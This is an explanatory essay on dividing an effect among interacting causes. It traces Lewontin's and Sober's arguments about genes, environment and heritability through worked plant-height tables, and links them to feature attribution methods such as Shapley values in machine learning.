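# Apportioning an effect among interacting causes, from Lewontin to feature attribution

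## Dividing an effect among its causes

Apportioning an effect means splitting it into amounts and assigning each amount to one of its causes. A company whose profit is the sum of its divisions' profits can do this with a ledger. Apportionment becomes difficult when causes interact, meaning that the difference one cause makes depends on the level of another. In the 1970s and 1980s, the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober raised this difficulty about genes and environment, asking whether any share of a trait belongs to each if the trait needs both. The same difficulty now arises in machine learning, where methods such as SHAP divide a model's output among its inputs.

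A hypothetical plant grows 10 units tall with neither genotype G nor fertilizer E, 12 with G alone, 14 with E alone, and 26 with both.

| | Without fertilizer | With fertilizer E |
|---|---|---|
| Without genotype G | 10 | 14 |
| With genotype G | 12 | 26 |

With both factors the plant is 16 units taller than with neither, and someone reading the table correctly could divide those 16 units between G and E in more than one way. G alone adds 2 and E alone adds 4, so the other 10 appear only when the two are combined. If we add G first and then E, we credit G with 2 and E with 14. If we add E first, we credit E with 4 and G with 12.

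Now change the two middle numbers, so that the heights run 10, 17, 19 and 26. The gain is again 16, but this time the answer is plainly 7 for G and 9 for E, because G adds 7 with or without the fertilizer and E adds 9 with or without G. (The starting 10 units are another matter. They too came from genes and soil, and neither table divides them.)

The second table is additive, but the first is not. A function is additive when it is a sum of terms that each depend on one cause. Let g be 1 when the plant has genotype G and 0 otherwise, and let e be 1 when it gets the fertilizer and 0 otherwise. The second table is then 10 + 7g + 9e. The first is 10 + 2g + 4e + 10ge, and its last term depends on both causes. No additive function can produce the first table, because G would have to add the same amount in both columns, and it adds 2 in one and 12 in the other.

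The same two cases arise in other fields. In finance, *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) calls attribution simple when the performance measure is additive. Its hard case is two features that achieve nothing separately but a great deal together. Climate modellers want to separate the effects of carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation on temperature. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) distinguishes listing all 2ⁿ terms for n factors from assigning one number to each factor. For the plant, the list of terms is 10, 2, 4 and 10, which follows directly from the table. The dispute is about how to turn that list into two shares, and whether to try.

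"Interaction" is also used more loosely to mean only that both causes are necessary. In that sense genes and environment interact in both tables, since a plant with no genes or no surroundings has no height. The philosopher Gry Oftedal calls this version of interactionism a truism that hardly anyone disputes and that leaves the nature–nurture controversy unresolved. According to Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021), in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, critics of the interactionist consensus complain that it merely changed the question from whether intelligence is innate to whether it is 50 or 70 percent genetic. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez themselves hold that causal complexity does not by itself rule out comparing causes. From here on, "interaction" has the strict sense, in which it is present in the plant table but not in the additive one.

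### Splitting the variation instead

Geneticists use the term "norm of reaction" for the full table or curve that shows which outcome each genotype gives in each environment. The plant table is a very small example. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, treats the norm of reaction as the real object of study. It is also hard to obtain. An experimenter can clone a plant and grow the copies in different soils, but nobody can raise copies of the same child in different homes.

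Researchers usually have a population in which a trait varies, and the standard tool for studying that variation is the analysis of variance, or ANOVA. It splits the variation in an outcome into main effects, one for each factor, and an interaction term. A main effect is the average outcome at one level of a factor minus the grand mean, the average over everyone.

Suppose a field holds equal numbers of all four kinds of plant. The grand mean is (10 + 12 + 14 + 26) / 4 = 15.5. Plants with G average 19 and plants without it average 12, so the main effect of G is plus or minus 3.5. Plants with fertilizer average 20 and the others 11, so the main effect of E is plus or minus 4.5. For a plant with both factors, adding the main effects to the grand mean gives 15.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 23.5. The plant's actual height is 26, and the difference of 2.5 is the interaction term.

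| Plant | Height | Grand mean | Main effect of G | Main effect of E | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 15.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| G only | 12 | 15.5 | +3.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| E only | 14 | 15.5 | −3.5 | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | 26 | 15.5 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +2.5 |

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the grand mean, is 38.75. Squaring the three components gives 12.25 for G, 20.25 for E and 6.25 for the interaction, which add up to 38.75. G therefore accounts for 32% of the variance, E for 52% and the interaction for 16%. The method uses squares because the unsquared components add up to 10.5, while the standard deviation of the heights is only about 6.2.

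The 32% is the heritability of height in this field, the proportion of the trait's variance in a population that the analysis assigns to genetic variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry distinguishes this broad measure from a narrow one, which counts only the genetic variance that comes from genes adding their effects together. The entry also includes a term for genotypes that are more common in some environments than in others. That term is zero here because the four combinations are equally common.

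The same analysis of the additive table gives identical main effects, plus or minus 3.5 and plus or minus 4.5. So the main effects alone cannot distinguish a field where fertilizer adds 9 units to every plant from a field where it adds 4 to some and 14 to others. The interaction share is just 16%, even though 10 of the 16 extra units in the tallest plant appear only when both factors are present.

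### Why the shares mattered

Percentages of this kind became a public issue in 1969, when the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published a long article on IQ and schooling in the *Harvard Educational Review*. He argued, according to his later summary (Jensen 1978), that individual variation in IQ is largely genetic, and that it is a reasonable hypothesis that genetic factors are strongly implicated in the average gap between white and black Americans. Race took up less than a tenth of the article but caused most of the uproar. According to *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman 2022), Jensen drew his conclusion about the difference between groups from the high heritability of IQ within white populations. Lewontin answered in 1970 with examples from plants. Two inbred strains may each have no genetic variation, so that heritability is zero in both, while the difference between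 them is entirely genetic. Conversely, heritability can be 100% within each population while the gap between them is purely environmental.

Jensen (1975), in *The Meaning of Heritability in the Behavioral Sciences*, conceded that heritability within groups does not logically imply anything about differences between them, though he thought it could still bear on what is probable. According to Ned Block's *How heritability misleads about race*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray still argued as if a 15-point difference in IQ could be divided into a genetic part and an environmental part.

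Even the size of each cause's share depends on the scale used. Jensen (1970), in *The Heritability of Intelligence*, told general readers that genes outweigh environment by 2 to 1 in accounting for differences in IQ. A heritability of 80%, roughly the figure in the 1969 article, divides the variance 4 to 1. The two ratios agree if the first compares standard deviations and the second compares variances, but a reader who wants to know how much is genetic is unlikely to recognize them as the same finding.

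Jensen also denied that interaction was a real problem for IQ. He took the published data on identical twins reared apart and checked whether the difference between two twins rose or fell with their average score. He found no significant trend, and put the burden of proof on the critics. His result is evidence against interactions like the one in the plant table, where the genotype with the higher average also responds more to fertilizer, but the test can miss others. Suppose one genotype scores 10 and 20 in two environments and another scores 14 and 16. Both average 15, so twins raised one in each environment would show no trend, although the first genotype is five times as sensitive as the second.

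### The same request made of a trained model

A trained model is a function that takes in features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit past data. A model that fit the plant table perfectly would be the formula 10 + 2g + 4e + 10ge.

Feature attribution assigns each input of a model a number for its part in an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as the narrow problem of decomposing a single prediction into contributions from the features. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) explains it to medical readers by comparing a patient's predicted risk to a debt, toward which each recorded feature has to supply some of the points. This is the same problem as the plant question, with 16 points to divide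 between two features. The same paper notes that attribution methods give the same result for additive models, though this holds only if they compare the case with the same starting point. The methods can give different results when the model contains interactions, and much of the field, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), relies on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

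*AGOP-IxG* (2026) calls attribution the "explainability layer" of automated decisions in regulated fields, where people use explanations to contest a refusal, audit a system for fairness or meet a disclosure rule. No method in its benchmark did best across all conditions. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) warns that an attribution can look plausible even when the underlying model is unreliable, and that someone might use it to justify a decision in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending.

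Suppose the numbers in the plant table were credit scores, with g standing for a steady job and e for a long credit history. An applicant with both scores 26. If an explanation of the score gives the job a single number, the applicant may well read it as the number of points the score would drop if they lost the job. But losing the job would lower this applicant's score by 12 points, and would lower the score of someone with no credit history by 2, so one number cannot be right for both people.

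### Three questions that share a wording

"How much is due to G?" can ask for at least three different things.

One can ask what would happen if G changed. The norm of reaction answers this without dividing the effect into shares. Fertilizer adds 4 units to a plant without G and 14 to a plant with it. For a model, one can change the input and run the function again. This shows how the model responds, but whether the world would respond the same way depends on how the data came about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most attribution methods compute associations, which are causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and that seldom hold.

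The question of how much of an effect is due to G can mean how much of the variation in a population is associated with G. For the field of plants the answer is 32%, but we can infer very little from that figure about what would happen if something changed. Lewontin points out that a simple change in the environment can completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 1.0, which is why inborn errors of metabolism can be cured.

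The question can also be how much of one particular outcome is due to G, such as the 26 units of the tallest plant. The last row of the ANOVA table divides only that plant's deviation from the population mean. The 3.5 units in G's column show how plants with G compare with the rest of the field. They are not part of the plant's 26 units in the way that a division's profit is part of a company's, and another 2.5 units of the deviation belong to no single cause. Jensen defended something close to reading the row as an answer, calling it a misconception that heritability applies only to populations and not to individuals. But his own definition limits that claim, since he wrote that the model never analyzes the absolute measurement, only its deviation from the population mean. Lewontin's position is that the question has no answer when causes interact, whereas a Shapley value gives one by averaging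 over the orders in which the causes could be added.

The word "local" causes a good deal of confusion because it has three senses here. When Lewontin calls ANOVA a local analysis, he means that its result holds only for one distribution of genotypes and environments. Sober uses "local" for almost the opposite, something that the facts about the single case determine, whatever the rest of the population is like. In research on explaining models, a local explanation concerns a single prediction rather than the whole model. "Population-bound", "intrinsic" and "about a single prediction" are safer terms for these three senses. An attribution score can be about a single prediction without being intrinsic. Most methods, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes, compute their scores relative to a chosen reference distribution, and a different choice can change the scores even if the model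 and the case stay the same.

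## Lewontin's argument that interacting causes have no separate amounts

Lewontin's 1974 paper was a comment on two articles in which the geneticist Newton Morton and his colleagues examined existing estimates of heritability for human traits. Morton had warned readers not to treat heritability as a measure of how well a treatment or a change of environment would work. Lewontin agreed, but he blamed the linear models behind the estimates as well as careless readers. Morton's articles also relied on those models.

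### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin begins by separating two questions that geneticists ask about causes. The first is which of several alternative causes produced a patient's disorder. One patient may have inherited two copies of a rare harmful gene, while another has the same symptoms because the environment acted on many common genes of small effect. Lewontin thinks it is worth telling such patients apart where possible, because they may need different treatment and their parents face different risks of having another affected child.

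Other causes act together in every case. Everyone's height comes from genes working through a particular series of environments, so nobody can sort people into those whose height is genetic and those whose height is environmental. Lewontin considered "nature versus nurture" a pseudo-question that came from mistaking joint causes for alternative ones. He saw the same mistake in the term "phenocopy", which geneticists use for an abnormality that resembles the effect of a mutation but supposedly comes from the environment. The mutant and the phenocopy both need genes and an environment. He argued that the difference between them, if there is one, is that the mutant involves a single gene of large effect and the phenocopy involves many genes of small effect.

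In his best-known example, two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But suppose one man prepares the mortar while the other does all the laying. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would then be an absurd way to measure what each man contributed. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and how much to water, or how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes. When causes interact to produce an event, he concludes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

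In the mortar example, we can measure the volumes of brick and mortar, and they add up to the volume of the wall, but we have no reason to treat a litre of mortar as the mixer's share of the work. If one of two bricklayers stays at home, the wall is smaller only by the bricks he would have laid, whereas without the mixer there is no proper wall.

The plant table falls somewhere between these cases. Lewontin claims that no part of the effect can be divided between the factors, not just the 10 units that remain after crediting each factor with what it adds alone. The table gives this claim some support. G adds 2 units to a plant without fertilizer, but the tallest plant would lose 12 units without G. Nothing about the tallest plant identifies 2 of its 26 units as the ones G produced by itself.

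Dividing a man's height into inches due to each cause raises another difficulty, which would remain even if no causes interacted in the strict sense. The additive plant table, for example, doesn't show how to divide the starting 10 units between genes and soil. Lewontin allows separate amounts only where causes are "utterly independent", and his wall examples don't settle whether additive causes like these qualify. Sober later separated the two difficulties by distinguishing what a cause contributes from the difference it makes.

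Lewontin supports his conclusion about the single case with analogies rather than a proof. Northcott (2006) writes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that the conclusion is widely accepted, but adds that one factor may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population than another.

### A different object of study

That possibility is why researchers turned to the analysis of variance. If we can't ask how much of a plant's height is due to its genes, we can ask how much of its deviation from the average height goes with its genotype. Lewontin's complaint is that this substitutes a new object of study for the old one "almost without noticing it". The equation is the one that split the heights in the evenly mixed field, with a remainder added for measurement error and accidents of development:

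height − grand mean = main effect of genotype + main effect of environment + interaction + remainder

Lewontin calls this equation a tautology. The interaction term is defined as whatever is left after the two main effects for a given combination, and the remainder accounts for any difference that is still left. The equation would therefore hold for any four heights in the table.

The charge is narrower than it sounds. The definitions guarantee that the tallest plant's terms add up to its deviation of 10.5 units, but they don't guarantee that the genotype's term is 3.5 rather than zero. That value is a finding about the field, but Lewontin's point about units explains why it isn't a finding about how fertilizer or genes affect growth.

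Every term in the equation is in units of the outcome, so the environmental term is in units of height, not an amount of nitrogen or a temperature. A small environmental term could mean that the soils hardly differ, or that they differ a great deal but the plants are insensitive to the differences. In the evenly mixed field, the environmental variance of 20.25 comes from a fertilizer that adds 9 units of height on average and reaches half the plants. A fertilizer that added 15 units but reached only one plant in ten would give the same variance. To tell the two apart, we would need a function that relates height to the measured amount of fertilizer, and the equation doesn't contain one.

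The genetic term has the same ambiguity, which anyone planning an intervention needs to resolve. The term may be small because the gene has little effect on the trait, or because everyone in the population carries the same version of a gene that has a large effect.

Shen and Feldman cite later research showing that this problem is worse than it first appeared. Parents pass on habits and knowledge as well as genes, and people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. Both can inflate estimates of heritability, so a high figure may partly reflect culture or the choice of partners.

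### The same plants in another field

Lewontin's other main objection is that the results apply only to the population in which they were measured. Suppose that in the plant table the farmer now fertilizes 90% of the plants instead of half. Half the plants still have genotype G, and the farmer spreads the fertilizer without regard to genotype.

| | Half the plants fertilized | 90% fertilized |
|---|---|---|
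| Grand mean | 15.5 | 19.1 |
| Variance for G | 12.25 (32%) | 30.25 (76%) |
| Variance for E | 20.25 (52%) | 7.29 (18%) |
| Variance for interaction | 6.25 (16%) | 2.25 (6%) |
| Total variance | 38.75 | 39.79 |

Heritability has risen from 32% to 76%, and genotype has replaced fertilizer as the larger source of variation. Yet the plants' biology has not changed. A plant with G and fertilizer still grows to 26 units, and plants with the other combinations grow to the same heights as before.

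G adds 12 units to a fertilized plant and 2 to an unfertilized one, so its average effect rose from 7 to 11 as more plants received fertilizer. Fertilizer still adds 9 units on average, but it now accounts for less of the variation because most plants have it. This is what Lewontin means when he says that genetic variance depends on the distribution of environments, and environmental variance on the distribution of genotypes. He calls the analysis's apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

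Lewontin argues that unrepresentative samples do not explain the difference. Even if the farmer measured every plant without error, the result would still be 32% in one field and 76% in the other.

Lewontin develops the point with a series of small graphs, most of which show norms of reaction for two genotypes, plotting a trait against temperature. In one graph, both lines rise with temperature but at different rates, and they cross. Suppose strain A grows to 12 units in the cold and 14 in the warmth, while strain B grows to 8 and 18. If the two temperatures are equally common, both strains average 13 and genotype accounts for none of the variance. If 90% of the plants grow in the cold, strain A averages 3.2 units more than strain B, and genotype accounts for 35% of the variance. A researcher who saw the plants only in the cold might well conclude that A was simply the better strain.

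Lewontin says that in such a case the analysis of variance gives an incorrect picture, because genotype has no effect "overall". This is a strange claim given his own argument, because the strains are equal overall only if we count every temperature equally, and that is one more choice of distribution. Shen and Feldman ask whether the canonical distribution would be a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history happened to produce. Lewontin's paper gives no reason to prefer the uniform one. His argument is safer when he sticks to the norm of reaction, which requires no averaging.

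Another graph illustrates canalisation, in which a trait stays nearly constant across the conditions a species has usually lived in but varies widely outside them. A study done under the usual conditions would find that neither genes nor environment made much difference, and would not show how a new environment might affect the trait.

### When removing a cause increases the variation

Although the variance is a sum of parts, removing one source of variation does not necessarily reduce the variance by that source's part. Lewontin says Jensen mistakenly assumed that it does when he explained genetic variance as the variation that would be left if the environment were held constant.

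In the evenly mixed field, the genetic variance is 12.25. If we hold the environment constant by fertilizing every plant, the heights are 14 and 26 and the variance is 36. If we fertilize none, the heights are 10 and 12 and the variance is 1. Neither variance equals 12.25, so Jensen's explanation fails.

The total variance can even go up. Suppose the farmer sows only plants with G and goes on fertilizing half of them. This removes all the genetic variation, which had accounted for 32% of the variance. But the heights are now 12 and 26, and the variance has risen from 38.75 to 49, because the farmer has kept the genotype that responds more to fertilizer. Lewontin shows the same effect with his graphs. He also gives the reverse case, in which fixing the temperature at a point where the genotypes differ most increases the variance. To predict the result of such a change, we need the norms of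 reaction, the current distributions of genotypes and environments, and a decision about which genotype or environment to keep, none of which the percentages can replace.

Northcott extends Lewontin's critique in a separate article and also concludes that the analysis of variance is a poor tool for measuring the strength of causes.

### The exception for additive causes

Lewontin allows one case in which the analysis of variance can reveal how causes work. If the lines on the graph are parallel, the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment, and he says the distributions of genotypes and environments become irrelevant.

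The additive plant table supports him on the main point, since G adds 7 units and the fertilizer adds 9 however many plants have either one. As Jensen expected, removing the genetic variation also lowers the variance from 32.5 to 20.25, which is exactly the environmental part. But "irrelevant" goes too far, because the percentages still depend on how many plants have G or the fertilizer. If the farmer fertilizes 90% of these plants instead of half, heritability rises from 38% to 63%.

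So a good deal depends on whether causes really are additive, and Lewontin considers four reasons people give for assuming it.

Some argue that, without evidence either way, we should prefer the simpler model and expect main effects to matter more than interactions. Lewontin calls this a prejudice. He argues that main effects may be large while a system is changing quickly, but that they disappear and interactions predominate as it approaches equilibrium, just as additive genetic variance disappears under natural selection. He admits that it isn't clear how this applies to genotype and environment, so his reply doesn't establish how large those interactions are.

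A more mathematical defence treats additivity as a first approximation, by analogy with a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point. The series starts with the function's value at that point, adds a straight-line term for each variable, and then adds terms for curvature and for variables acting together. Without these later terms, the approximation is additive.

Lewontin replies that the analogy undermines the argument it was meant to support, because those terms are reliable only near the chosen point. We can check this with the plant formula, 10 + 2g + 4e + 10ge, if we pretend that g and e can take any value between 0 and 1. Around the midpoint, the straight-line approximation is 15.5 + 7(g − ½) + 9(e − ½), which predicts a height of 23.5 for the tallest plant. Around the plant with neither factor, it is 10 + 2g + 4e, which predicts 16. The actual height is 26. The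 effect of G is 7 in the first approximation and 2 in the second, and each figure is correct for its own starting point. Lewontin says an analysis of variance is limited in the same way, because it describes what happens near the population's mean.

Others assume additivity because their own analysis of variance found little interaction. That is circular, since a population that covers a narrow range of conditions will usually show less interaction than one that covers the full range. In the field where 90% of the plants are fertilized, interaction accounts for 6% of the variance, although G has six times as large an effect on a fertilized plant as on an unfertilized one.

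Finally, Lewontin accuses some people of assuming additivity because it suits their purposes. His example is a graph from Jensen's 1969 article, which shows how IQ might rise with the richness of the environment for different genotypes. The lines never cross, and they spread apart as the environment improves, so better schools would raise scores but widen the gaps. Lewontin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for the graph. Jensen's own test on separated twins doesn't support it either, since lines that spread apart this way should have produced the trend he failed to find.

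### What real norms of reaction look like

Lewontin's four replies show only that additivity needs evidence. To show that additivity is false, he turns to experiments, though he admits that there were few in 1974. He mentions that classic work by Jens Clausen and colleagues on plants from western North America found considerable departures from additivity, but his main example is Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky's 1944 study of fruit flies.

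They took copies of the fourth chromosome from a natural population of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* and examined flies that carried two identical copies of one of them. They could then raise many flies with the same fourth chromosomes at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C to see how well the larvae survived. Lewontin plots survival against temperature, with one line for each chromosome. A few lines stay low at every temperature, probably because those chromosomes each carry a single very harmful gene. Most of the others rise or fall with temperature by different amounts, and many cross. For these flies, it makes little sense to ask which chromosome is best for survival without specifying the temperature.

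The plot is good evidence that strong interactions occur, but weaker evidence about how common they are, because wild flies rarely carry two identical copies of a whole chromosome, and survival in fruit flies may be a poor guide to other traits and species. Shen and Feldman report that in 1982 Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta published experiments on the number of bristles in strains of the same fruit fly species, and again found that different strains responded differently to temperature.

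### Effects and factors

The flies' environment was easy to describe, since it was a temperature. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, thinks this makes Lewontin's graphs misleading. In an ordinary crop trial, the researcher knows only that a variety did better at one location than at another. The two locations may differ in soil, rainfall, pests and much else, and the analysis of variance doesn't identify which of these mattered. Lewontin puts a single continuous factor along the bottom of every graph, which makes it look easy to trace the effect of a location to a measurable cause, when in studies of human beings this is very hard.

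Taylor examines the problem using examples from Lewontin's 1982 book *Human Diversity*. In one, a gardener plants a seed from each of two inbred varieties in each of several pots of different soil. Lewontin says the difference in height between the varieties is entirely genetic because both grew in the same set of soils. Taylor estimates the heights from Lewontin's drawing, in arbitrary units, as 4, 7, 2 and 1 for one variety and 3, 3, 1 and 1 for the other, so the difference is 1, 4, 1 or 0, depending on the soil. A difference that changes with the soil isn't purely genetic in any useful sense. Taylor concludes that we can say only that it is associated with some combination of genetic and environmental factors.

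In the other example, Lewontin plants genetically varied seeds in two pots of washed sand and gives one pot a solution without nitrogen. He says heritability within each pot is 1, because the plants in a pot differ only in their genes. Taylor says it is 0, because a fresh handful of seeds in the same pot would show no correlation with the first. The figure would be 1 only if the gardener could clone each seed and plant it again.

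These criticisms come from someone who shares Lewontin's doubts about heritability, and they leave the claim about bricks and mortar untouched. What they weaken is his remedy. Lewontin himself insisted that a main effect in units of height isn't a measured cause, but his advice to study norms of reaction assumes that we already know which cause to put on the axis. (The plant table makes the same assumption, since it simply names fertilizer as the factor.)

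### Genes that change the environment

In closing, Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance can help to predict how fast selection will change a population, or to reconstruct how selection acted in the past, but only if researchers also separate the additive part of the genetic variance from the rest. He thinks it has no use for guiding interventions in human lives, and he suggests that geneticists stop looking for "better methods of estimating useless quantities".

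The sociologist Jeremy Freese (2006) thinks it is a mistake to call heritability useless. In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, he agrees that heritability depends on the population and is a poor substitute for knowing how causes act, but maintains that it is still a fact about that population. He also credits the many findings of high heritability with gradually making social scientists less reluctant to consider genes at all. Defenders of heritability have built on the same idea that a figure can be meaningful relative to a population.

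Freese also thinks Lewontin understated the difficulty. A norm of reaction treats genotype and environment as things a researcher can vary separately. That works for a potted plant, but people's genes affect which environments they end up in. Freese compares this to a plant whose genotype changes the sandiness of its own soil. His example is a new medical treatment that patients must manage themselves. Partly inherited personality traits may affect who keeps to the regimen, and those traits matter to the disease only once the treatment exists. A medical advance could therefore reduce the heritability that comes from the biology of a disease and increase the heritability that comes from who benefits. A gene can even have an effect without being active in the body, if a person learns of a genetic risk and takes precautions.

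Lewontin had noticed one path of this kind, in which genes affect skin colour, an employer discriminates by skin colour, and the victims earn less. In an analysis of variance, this would appear as heritability of economic success.

The same problem arises with the plants if the farmer fertilizes only those with genotype G. Every plant is then either 10 or 26 units tall, and genotype accounts for all of the variance in height if we sort the plants by genotype, as fertilizer does if we sort them by fertilizer. The norm of reaction hasn't changed, but the field contains no plants with only one of the two factors, so nobody who studied only this field could find out that G and fertilizer interact.

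## Sober's distinction between contributing and making a difference

Lewontin does not explain why apportionment works for two bricklayers but not for genes and environment. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1994, reprinted from a 1988 article), Sober looks for an explanation, starting with a case in which apportionment works.

### A particle under two forces

Suppose a charged particle accelerates under gravity and an electrical force, and we want to know which force is more responsible for the acceleration. Newton's law of gravity relates the gravitational force to mass, and Coulomb's law relates the electrical force to charge. Sober calls these source laws. He calls F = ma a consequence law, because it converts a force into an acceleration. If gravity exerts 6 newtons on a 2 kg particle and the electrical force is 4 newtons in the same direction, gravity accounts for 3 m/s² of the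 acceleration and the electrical force for 2 m/s².

In this case, asking what each force contributed to the acceleration seems interchangeable with asking what difference each force made to it. Sober answers both questions by asking how much acceleration there would have been if one force had acted without the other. Gravity alone would produce 3 and electricity alone 2, which add up to the actual 5. Removing gravity from the pair also lowers the acceleration by 3. The answer is intrinsic because it depends only on this particle and the forces acting on it, not on how any other particle is moving.

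Sober traces this agreement to a principle that John Stuart Mill named in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). For Mill, causes compose when their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill thought composition was "by far the more ordinary case".

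Even this example is additive only if we describe the effect as a displacement rather than a distance. Suppose the forces carry the body 3 metres north and 4 metres east, leaving it 5 metres from where it started. Without the northward force it would have been 4 metres away, and without the eastward force 3, so the forces make differences of 1 and 2 metres, which don't add up to 5. In the particle example, if electricity pushed against gravity, gravity would contribute 3 and electricity −2, giving an acceleration of 1. Each force would still have a definite contribution, but gravity's share of the acceleration would be 300%.

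### Jane's height

Sober then asks about the height of a person called Jane. The test that worked for the particle fails here, because neither genes without an environment nor an environment without genes would produce a person at all. He concludes that the question of how much each contributed to her height has no answer. We can still ask how much difference each made, but only if we specify which other genes or which other environment we are comparing hers with. In practice, these alternatives come from her population.

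Sober shows the effect of this choice with a table of three genotypes and three environments, in which genes make no difference in one population and environment makes none in another. The following heights, in centimetres, are invented but have the same feature. Jane has genotype G2 and grew up in environment E2.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| G2 | 150 | **160** | 160 |
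| G3 | 160 | 170 | 170 |

Now place Jane in three populations, each with an equal number of people in every cell it includes. (Sober's article calculates a main effect by subtracting the row or column mean from the height in the cell. The figures here keep to the standard definition.)

| Population | Grand mean | Main effect of Jane's genotype | Main effect of Jane's environment | Share of variance for genotype |
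|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 in E1 and E2 | 155 | 0 | +5 | 0% |
| G2 and G3 in E2 and E3 | 165 | −5 | 0 | 100% |
| All nine combinations | 160 | −3.3 | +3.3 | 50% |

In the first group, Jane is 5 cm taller than average, and the analysis attributes the whole difference to her environment. In the second group, she is 5 cm shorter than average, and the analysis attributes the whole difference to her genes. She is 160 cm tall in both, and her body developed in the same way. If her genes had contributed a definite number of centimetres to her height, changing the group she is compared with could not have changed that number, so these main effects can't be measuring it.

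The philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller later made a similar point about the debate over nature and nurture. According to Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez, she argued that the nature–nurture question makes sense only if it is about differences in traits rather than the traits themselves, and about populations rather than individuals.

### Height particles

Sober imagines that genes and environment build an organism by supplying "height particles", each of which adds the same amount of height. If we could trace every particle to its source, we could measure how much Jane's genes contributed to her height by counting the particles they supplied. Her 160 cm might consist of 100 cm from her genes and 60 cm from her environment, and this split would not depend on the rest of the population.

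The particles would be a common currency, a quantity that several causes each supply, so that their amounts can be compared. Force is a common currency for gravity and electricity. Real genes and environments don't have one, as far as anyone knows. Sober conjectures that we can ask how much a cause contributes only if the causes are "commensurable in the way they produce their effects". The philosophers Mohan Matthen and André Ariew raised the same difficulty about evolution. According to *Comparing apples with oranges* (Northcott 2005), they found no common currency for comparing "forces" such as selection and genetic drift.

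Sober's conjecture moves the emphasis away from interaction. He holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intrinsic answer.

Suppose the plants in the plant table grow by receiving height particles. Genotype G supplies 2 units by itself and the fertilizer supplies 4 by itself. When both are present, each stimulates the other, so that G supplies 9 and the fertilizer supplies 7. The heights are still 10, 12, 14 and 26, as in the table. Although the causes interact strongly, 9 of the tallest plant's extra 16 units came from G and 7 came from the fertilizer. Removing G would make that plant 12 units shorter, because it would lose G's 9 units and the fertilizer would supply 3 fewer. G's contribution is therefore 9 and the difference it makes is 12, even though both quantities are well defined.

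The heights would still be 10, 12, 14 and 26 if G supplied 3 units in the tallest plant and the fertilizer supplied 13. So even if height particles existed, we would need to look inside the plant to work out the contributions, because the four heights alone don't determine them.

Additivity isn't sufficient either, as Jane's table shows. Moving from E1 to E2 adds 10 cm for every genotype, and moving from E2 to E3 adds nothing for any of them, so there is no interaction. But the importance of Jane's genes still ranges from nothing to everything, depending on which other people we include. Additivity makes the difference between two genotypes, such as G2 and G3, the same in every environment, but it gives us no way to split 160 cm.

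A cannon is an example from physics, where we can't blame our ignorance of the mechanism. On flat ground, and ignoring air resistance, the range of a cannonball depends on its muzzle velocity and the angle of the barrel:

range = velocity² × sin(2 × angle) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball fired at 100 metres per second and 45 degrees travels about 1,020 metres. At half the velocity it would travel 255 metres, and at an angle of 15 degrees it would travel 510. These changes would cost it 765 and 510 metres, which together come to more than the whole shot. We know everything relevant about how the ball flies, and we still can't say how many of the 1,020 metres came from the velocity and how many from the angle.

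We can make the formula additive by taking logarithms, since the logarithm of the range is the sum of a term for velocity, a term for angle and a constant. This additivity means that a given percentage change in velocity has the same percentage effect on range at every angle, but it doesn't give us a common unit for comparing metres per second with degrees.

### Counting the interaction twice

When we apply Sober's counterfactual test to the plant that is 26 units tall, the two questions that were interchangeable for the particle no longer are. Without G the plant would be 14 units tall, so G makes a difference of 12. Without fertilizer (E) it would be 12 units tall, so E makes a difference of 14. These differences add up to 26, but only 16 units need explaining, because a plant with neither factor grows to 10.

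The extra 10 units appear because the interaction is counted twice. G's 12 consists of the 2 units it adds alone and the 10 that need both factors, while E's 14 consists of its own 4 and the same 10. If we instead add each factor to a plant that has neither, as Sober does with the forces, we get 2 and 4, which sum to only 6 because the interaction isn't counted at all. For the particle, adding a force and removing it gave the same numbers, so there was no need to choose between the two methods.

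(The fact that the losses add up to the plant's full height is an accident of these numbers, since the starting height and the interaction both happen to be 10. If every plant were 5 units taller, the tallest would be 31 and the losses would still sum to 26.)

Both losses are correct, and 14 is the right answer for a farmer who wants to know what would happen without the fertilizer. But 12 and 14 are not parts of one total, because each results from a different change to the same plant.

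Epidemiologists know this problem from a measure they often report, the population attributable fraction. It is the overall risk of a disease minus the risk among people without some exposure, divided by the overall risk. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that fractions calculated for one exposure at a time usually add up to more than 100%. The same heart attack may have been preventable by lowering either blood pressure or cholesterol, in which case it counts toward both fractions.

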